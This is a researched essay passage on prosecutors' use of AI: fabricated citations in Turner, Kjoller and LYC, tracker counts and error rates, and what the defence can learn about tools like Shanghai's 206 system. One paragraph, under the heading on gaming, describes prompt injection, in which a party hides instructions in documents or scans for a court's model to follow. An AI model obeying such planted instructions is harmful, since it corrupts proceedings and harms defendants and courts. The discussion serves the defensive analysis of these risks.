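A victim statement tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. English judges consider the harm but disregard the victim's opinion about the sentence. The statement is valuable because it comes from the victim. Suppose a victim tells an officer, "I don't sleep well and I've stopped walking home." If the officer has a model write the statement to get the highest sentence, it might say that the victim lives in constant fear. That claim has some basis in what the victim said, but it reflects the officer's aim.

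A legal database would not help here because the statement cites no law. The prosecutor would have to compare it with the officer's notes or ask how the officer had written it. Source tracing might show that each sentence was connected to the interview without showing that the model had exaggerated all of them.

In *Gibson*, the instruction given to the model was also at fault. A model that never invented case law would have prevented the problem in the other cases, but here a more capable model would probably have made it worse by writing a more persuasive statement, unless it refused the request. Rules for CPS staff would not have been enough either, because the document came from the police.

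### The cases compared

The table sets out the check that would have exposed each error, and how strong the evidence of AI use is.

| Case | Document | What was wrong | Check that would have exposed it | Evidence that AI was the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Brief to the trial court | Quotations that do not appear in any case | Search for the quoted words | The district attorney's public admission |
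| Kjoller | Answer to the Court of Appeal | Three non-existent cases, and real ones misdescribed | Look up the citations and read the real cases | The office's concession about "markings"; Maxwell's admission that she edited with AI |
| Two diversion cases | Two original and two amended briefs | An invented case and quotations, and wrong statements of law | Look up the citations and read the real cases | The same as in Kjoller |
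| *LYC* | Internal record of a charging review | One non-existent case, cited three times | Look up the number | The Guardian's report, not the judgment |
| CPS extradition case | Written submissions to the High Court | Non-existent cases | Look up the citations | The CPS's view that AI was the probable source |
| *Gibson* | Victim statement | Text written to obtain the highest sentence | Compare it with what the victim said | The officer's use of Copilot |

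A prosecutor can quickly check whether cited cases exist. At two minutes per citation, a dozen would take 24 minutes. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it. The amended briefs in the diversion cases suggest that hurried corrections are most likely to fail at this second check.

Prosecutors cannot rely on a judge or an opponent to catch errors they miss themselves. The judge in the Turner case found the invented quotations, but Santina and colleagues cite another California case in which a court signed a lawyer's draft order that cited invented cases. Busy judges also tend to trust public prosecutors, which makes a false citation from a prosecutor more dangerous than one from someone the court does not know.

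### What the trackers count

Several people keep public lists of such cases. The best known is the database of Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC. It collects legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced invented content. Its total was 569 on 20 November 2025, according to the *Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2025), in which 22 academics urged the California Supreme Court to take up Kjoller's case. By August 2026 Charlotin had counted more than 130 instances in California alone, according to CalMatters.

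When the ABA Journal reported on Kjoller's case in November 2025, only one of the database's 569 entries was a prosecution case, and it came from Israel. This is poor evidence that prosecutors are more careful than other lawyers. The database did not yet include the Turner brief, although the district attorney of Nevada County had already admitted that it contained AI errors. A list built from legal decisions will miss an error if the judge deals with it by letting the prosecutor withdraw the brief.

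Prosecutors' errors may also be harder to find. A party to a commercial dispute may pay several lawyers to attack every citation, but a criminal defendant often relies on a public defender with hundreds of files, and most defendants plead guilty before anyone argues about the law. When it supported sanctions in Kjoller's case, the California Public Defenders Association similarly argued that prosecutors' mistakes are less likely to come to light.

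*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list of British cases kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, reached 100 cases on 28 October 2026. It includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, so the total is not a count of proven uses of AI. Including suspected cases is sensible for a list meant to warn lawyers, because courts often have no reason to establish where a false citation came from. Lee has also said that the list may include only a small share of cases, since many lower courts do not publish their decisions.

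Trackers can also put a case in the wrong category. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked enough but said she had not used generative AI to write that section. The court referred her to its disciplinary counsel without determining where the cases had come from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* among its 48 incidents and named generative AI as the system involved. The lawyer's denial might be false, as the early denials in Nevada County seem to have been. Still, a list of AI errors should distinguish a court's finding from a guess.

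People invented or garbled citations before language models existed. They misremembered names, copied mistakes from textbooks and occasionally lied. Now that people readily suspect AI, some of these human errors will probably end up in the trackers too.

### Why known cases do not give an error rate

The number of known errors depends on three things besides luck:

known errors = documents × share with an invented authority × chance that someone finds and publicises it

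The trackers count only incidents that become public, and very different error rates can produce the same count. For the Crown Prosecution Service, they list two incidents involving invented authorities. The service prosecutes about 485,000 cases a year. Suppose, for simplicity, that each case produces one document. If one document in 1,000 contained an invented case, there would be 485 such documents, and the public would hear of about two if each had a 0.4% chance of being discovered. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be about five, and the public would hear of about two if the chance were 40%.

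Errors are also much more likely to be discovered in some documents than in others. For *R v J* to come to light, the boy's lawyers had to challenge the decision in the High Court, the CPS had to send them the record, and somebody had to look up the case. Very few charging decisions get that far. A brief like the one in Kjoller's case goes straight to an opponent who wants to find fault with it. Known cases therefore come mostly from court filings, even if internal documents contain just as many errors.

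This makes it hard to compare countries. Chinese software drafts review reports that, like the CPS record, are internal documents. A false statement of law in such a report could shape the decision to prosecute without appearing in the indictment. If a country's reports stay inside the office, a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that its prosecutors make fewer mistakes.

Finding one error can also lead people to look for others. After the judge had questioned the Turner brief and Kjoller's lawyers had found the errors in their own case, the defence had good reason to examine the office's other briefs, and it soon found the two diversion cases. Nevada County may have had an unusually bad problem, or its briefs may have been checked more closely than those of other counties.

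The growth in the number of cases is just as ambiguous. In *Noland*, the court wrote that the problem was getting worse. But the number can rise because more lawyers use AI, more opponents check citations, or more judges mention the subject in their rulings, so it can keep rising even if each new model produces fake citations less often than the one before.

A prosecution office could measure its error rate at little expense by drawing briefs at random and having an outsider look up every citation. If 300 briefs contained no invented authority, the office could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its briefs contained any, because at a rate of 1%, 300 random briefs would all be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At ten citations per brief and two minutes per citation, the check would take 100 hours.

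Nevada County's audit could have provided an error rate if the office had published how many briefs it reviewed, how it chose them and what errors it found. A sample of briefs would still not measure errors in charging records, so the CPS would need a separate sample of documents like the record in *LYC*.

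## What the defence and the public can find out

The boy's lawyers in *LYC* received the prosecutor's written record only because they had taken the CPS to the High Court, and the record allowed them to discover that *R v J* did not exist. Most defendants never see such a record. An office could tell them that it used a software tool, what the tool produced in their case, how it works, and how often it makes mistakes.

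### One plea negotiation

Suppose the courier admits stealing the bicycle, and the owner has written a letter of forgiveness. Prosecutor Ma turns the screen towards the courier and the defence lawyer, Deng. The system predicts ten months without a plea and eight with one, and Ma offers to recommend eight. But the system missed the letter. With the 10% reduction for forgiveness, the figures would be nine and seven, so Ma is offering a month more than the formula gives.

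If Deng knows that a program produced the figures, Deng can ask which facts it used. Otherwise, Deng may assume the eight months is Ma's own estimate and argue about how serious the theft was. Knowing that Ma used a tool does not correct any errors by itself, but unless Deng knows this, Deng has no reason to ask for anything else.

The output is the most useful thing to have in this negotiation. A page setting out the calculation would show a reduction for the plea but none for forgiveness. Deng could then show Ma the letter, and Ma could correct the figure in minutes, without either of them understanding the software.

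An explanation of how the system works would help Deng in other cases too. It would cover an older program's rules and weights, or a language model's version, the office's instructions to it and the documents it received. Deng would learn nothing from the language model's billions of internal numbers. But if Deng learned that the system skips handwritten pages, Deng could look for handwritten letters in every client's file.

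An error rate would show how far to trust the figure only if the office broke it down by type of case. In the earlier example, the office tested the system on 500 closed theft cases and found ten mistakes, or 2%. Suppose 40 of those cases included a letter of forgiveness, and eight of the ten mistakes were among those 40. The error rate would then be 20% in cases with a letter and about 0.4% in the others. Ma could use the overall rate to defend the offer, but Deng would need to know the rate for cases with a letter.

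### What the defence sees of the 206 system

Wu and Lin found that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that prosecutors are using it.

Some defence lawyers learn of a predicted sentence because prosecutors may show it to them during plea negotiations. But the prosecutor chooses when to show it, and has no reason to if the prediction is lower than the sentence they want to propose. Defence lawyers will therefore tend to see the predictions that support the prosecution's offer.

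Chinese defence lawyers are allowed to read the case file once the procuratorate starts considering whether to prosecute, so Deng could find the owner's letter there. The calculation and the draft review report are internal. If Ma proposed eight months without explaining the figure, Deng might assume that it already included a reduction for the letter.

The Supreme People's Court's 2022 Opinions on AI require that the relevant authorities be able to examine the logic of judicial AI, but according to the Blavatnik School of Government, they do not specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI. The guide to AI agents that 孟 and 刘 wrote for courts requires a complete log of what an agent does, but it also contains no duty to inform the parties. An office could therefore hold the record that Deng needs without having to disclose that it exists.

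### Trade secrets, deliberation and gaming

Companies that supply these systems claim that their algorithms are trade secrets, and a competitor could profit from reading the code. But Deng doesn't need the code to notice a missing reduction, and publishing an error rate wouldn't reveal the code. Shanghai has already published long lists of what its system must extract and check, because companies had to know what they were bidding for.

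Guo and Yang would require suppliers to disclose their code for experts in law, computing and sociology to examine. They acknowledge that an algorithm's decisions can be hard to explain even with the source code. The code, which suppliers have the strongest claim to keep as a trade secret, is therefore the information that would help an ordinary defence lawyer least.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score whose maker kept the formula secret, as long as the score came with written warnings about its limits. The court allowed this partly because the defendant could check the answers used to calculate the score. On that reasoning, Deng would have a good claim to see the facts behind the eight months. The ruling does not bind a Chinese procuratorate, and it concerned a score that the court received.

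Another argument for secrecy is that prosecutors need to think in private. A good charging memo discusses the weaknesses of the case, and a prosecutor who expected the defence to read it might leave them out. American federal rules therefore shield from disclosure most internal documents that government lawyers write while preparing a prosecution.

This is a good reason to protect some prompts. If Song asks a model to find the weakest point in the owner's statement, the request reveals how Song sees the case. The reason is weaker for a recommended sentence that the system calculated before any prosecutor had thought about it. It is weaker still once Ma has shown that recommendation to the courier to get a plea.

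The last argument is that people will game a system they understand. The courier might ask the owner for a letter only to get the reduction. But sentencing rules offer reductions partly to encourage compensation and forgiveness, and defence lawyers already advise their clients accordingly.

孟 and 刘 describe a more serious kind of gaming. A party could hide instructions in a document, image, recording or scan, and a model that processed the file might follow them. They say that courts should not, in principle, feed raw case documents straight into an agent. This danger is a good reason to keep the details of security filters confidential, but not to hide that a tool exists, since anyone who suspects that a model will read a document can try to plant an instruction in it. Showing Deng the calculation would not make such an attack easier.

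### Public registers and declarations to the court

Britain publishes transparency records for algorithmic tools in central government. The record for the Crown Prosecution Service's letter-drafting tool lists the supplier, the model version and the number of requests, so the public can learn that the tool exists and roughly how it works.

The record contains much less about performance, with no test results or error rate. The CPS wrote its own prompts for the tool and did not publish them. According to the record, the service may also switch to other GPT models, so a reader cannot be sure which one drafted a particular letter. Under appeals, it states that the tool is not used for decision making and refers people to the ordinary complaints procedure.

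That answer is reasonable for letters, but it depends on how the office describes the tool. An office could give the same answer about a program that summarises police files if it called the program administrative, and the suspect in the Leeds bar fight would not learn that a summary had left out the bottle. A register of official tools also misses unofficial use, such as the AI answer in an internet search that was the reported source in *R v J*.

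Some courts require lawyers to declare any use of AI in the documents they file. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*, the Federal Court of Canada, the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba and the Supreme Court of Yukon require this, but courts in Alberta, Quebec, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador do not. Of the three that do, only the Manitoba and Yukon courts try ordinary crimes. In *Parity in Practice*, a paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, Clark (2026) reports that nearly two dozen US jurisdictions require lawyers to declare that they used AI or that they have verified the document.

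At least one prosecutor has broken a rule requiring disclosure of AI use. In February 2026 a judge in Kenosha County, Wisconsin, sanctioned District Attorney Xavier Solis, who had used AI in a burglary case filing without disclosing it and had cited false authorities. County policy requires anyone who prepares a document with AI to name the tool and describe its "limitations or potential biases", according to Newser's *Wisconsin Judge Sanctions DA for Using AI in Filings*. The judge also dismissed the case, but for a different reason. A defence lawyer quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenosha County (Wisconsin) DA Sanctioned for AI Hallucinations* (2026) explained that the evidence from a hearing about two years earlier did not show probable cause.

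A declaration gives the other side a reason to check a document carefully, although opponents should look up citations anyway. It can also become a formality. Under a federal court rule in Texas, a lawyer who files a brief without a disclosure certifies that it was prepared without generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* describes a civil case in which a judge punished a lawyer for such a false certification. The rule worked there because the lawyer admitted using ChatGPT, but a court might have no way to tell if a lawyer denied it.

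The most demanding of these rules comes from a Chinese court and applies to litigants. While deciding whether an arbitration agreement was valid, the Xiamen Maritime Court suspected that a lawyer had used AI to write a submission. It ordered the lawyer to disclose the tool, its purpose and the passages it had helped to produce, and to confirm that a qualified person had checked them. In September 2025 the court issued trial guidelines for everyone who litigates before it. The Blavatnik School reports that litigants who use AI on evidence, important facts or anything else that could affect the outcome must also disclose their input data, their prompts and how they verified the result.

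| Rule | Who discloses | What the tool produced | How it works | How often it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British transparency record for the letter tool | The CPS, to the public | No | Supplier and model, without the prompts | No |
| Kenosha County policy | Anyone who files a document prepared with AI | No | Name and limitations of the tool | No |
| Xiamen guidelines | Litigants | The generated passages | Settings, inputs and prompts | No, but they must explain how they checked |

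A company in a Xiamen shipping dispute therefore has to disclose more about a paragraph in its brief than a Shanghai prosecutor does about the courier's predicted sentence. The Xiamen court gave fairness and the integrity of the proceedings as its reasons, and these apply at least as strongly when someone may go to prison.

### Disclosure of evidence

The older duties to disclose evidence apply whatever software a prosecutor uses. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. If a model's draft in a bicycle theft case mentions a message in which the owner offered to lend the bicycle, the prosecutor has to disclose the message but probably not the draft. The result is much the same under English law.

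These duties depend on someone having found the message. On 14 July 2026 the British government accepted proposals to let technology, including AI, identify relevant material and flag what the defence should receive. Eddison-Cook (2026) points out in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* that this is the first official approval for doing so without a human reading the material. The government approved this because the average fraud case now contains more than four million documents.

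The government was more cautious about letting the defence test the results. A review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher recommended that prosecutors certify in each Crown Court case that any AI tool was correctly configured and competently operated. The government declined, citing agencies' concerns about personal certification, and will rely on organisation-wide assurance instead. It accepted only "in principle" that the defence should be able to propose search terms and see the results, with a judge deciding disputes. It is still considering how much to reveal about the tools.

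Search terms are probably the more valuable of the two proposals. Suppose 2,000 of four million documents would help the defence and the software finds 95% of them. The other 100 are scattered among nearly four million documents, or about one in 40,000. Someone choosing documents at random would need to read about 120,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. A defendant who remembers a conversation with a particular accountant in March could find the relevant messages with one search.

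A certificate would still have been useful because it would name someone the defence could question in that case. An agency's general assurance that it tests its tools does not show that an officer set up a particular search properly. Eddison-Cook suggests having a single joint expert explain to the court how the prosecution used the software, but doubts that this would work in the largest cases and expects it to be expensive.

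### Charging decisions, prompts and drafts

No rule in force in China, England or the United States appears to specifically require prosecutors to tell a suspect that they used a language model to help with a charging decision. Kenosha's policy would presumably cover a criminal complaint written with AI's help, because the prosecutor files it with the court, but it would not cover an internal memo recommending the charge.

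Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police to be transparent about using generative AI to write reports, as Lawyers in Lafayette's *Are AI Generated Police Reports Legal in California* explains. Police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, so a defence lawyer can try to obtain it and see what the officer changed. The law does not cover a prosecutor's charging memo based on that report.

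Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system will be able to ask what part the system played. However, national or EU law can restrict this right, and police and prosecutors will register most of their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database.

No court appears to have decided whether a defendant may read a prosecutor's prompts or drafts. In the closest criminal ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read a defendant's written exchanges with an AI platform because they were neither protected communications with a lawyer nor lawyers' work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, another court protected AI-assisted work. Both cases involved consumer tools, according to NAAG's *AI Emerging Tech Brief* (2026), a newsletter for American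 attorneys general. A prosecutor working in a closed office system would have a better claim to confidentiality than Heppner had.

In a copyright case, OpenAI asked for the prompts that *New York Times* staff had entered into an internal AI tool. The court refused because OpenAI had not shown that the prompts were relevant or the request proportionate, as Wang and Cooper report in *您的 AI 提示词是否可披露？*. A defence lawyer would also find it hard to show that a prompt matters before seeing it, and harder still without knowing that the prosecutor used a model.

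Kjoller's case may produce a more direct answer. In their letter to the California Supreme Court, the 22 academics objected that by refusing an investigation, the lower courts had prevented anyone from learning whether the office had used AI, which tools it had used, and how and how often these had produced errors. A referee who takes evidence on sanctions could ask about all of this. But that inquiry began with citations that the defence could look up, and Kjoller's lawyers would have had no such way to detect a one-sided charging memo.

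### Giving the defence the same tools

Wu and Lin propose giving the defence access to the algorithmic tools that prosecutors use. Guo and Yang want the accused to have the right to know about the use of AI, decide whether it should be used, see the data and algorithms, receive an explanation and get expert help. They believe that AI widens the existing gap between prosecution and defence, and that sentencing negotiations are fair only if the defence has some bargaining power.

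In the courier's negotiation, access to the system would let Deng correct the mistake. Deng could enter the facts, including the letter, and get a recommendation of seven months. Deng could also search for similar cases in which courts imposed less, and would learn over time which facts the system tends to miss. Chinese defence lawyers can already use a commercial program, Fa Xiaotao, to find similar cases and see how they ended. Deng could use it to find arguments independently of Ma's system, but it cannot show why that system recommends eight months.

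Access would not correct an error that both sides' copies share. If the system has learned undue harshness from past sentences, Deng's copy will recommend the same sentence as Ma's, and Deng will find it harder to call that sentence unreasonable. A model that leans towards prosecution, like the one Pulvino and colleagues tested, would create the same problem. A defence office might do better by using a different model or by instructing the model to look for reasonable doubt.

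The software also would not supply evidence that the police never collected, such as messages they did not copy. The courier might be in custody and willing to accept eight months to end the case, whatever the result of Deng's calculation.

A lack of money and time also limits what defence lawyers can find out. Clark argues that they have an ethical duty to use AI, but reports that many public defender offices and lawyers who practise alone lack both the better systems and the expertise to challenge their output. Defence lawyers also make the same mistakes as prosecutors. Clark describes one whose brief to the Illinois Supreme Court misrepresented the law, and who admitted at the hearing to using the chatbot Grok to learn about one of the main issues.

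Shared access would also need separate, confidential accounts. If Deng tested a possible defence on the procuratorate's system, Ma could learn from its logs what Deng was planning. If a defendant used a public chatbot instead, prosecutors might, after *Heppner*, be able to read what the defendant wrote.

For a case like the courier's, printing the calculation and handing it to Deng would achieve most of what access could, at almost no cost. Access matters more when the defence has to search millions of documents. Independent testing would help defendants whose lawyers have no time to check a calculation or search the documents. The academics' letter cites a 2024 study in which legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools have changed since then, but researchers could measure their errors because they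 had access to them. Nobody outside the Chinese authorities and their suppliers can do the same with the 206 system unless a procuratorate gives them access.
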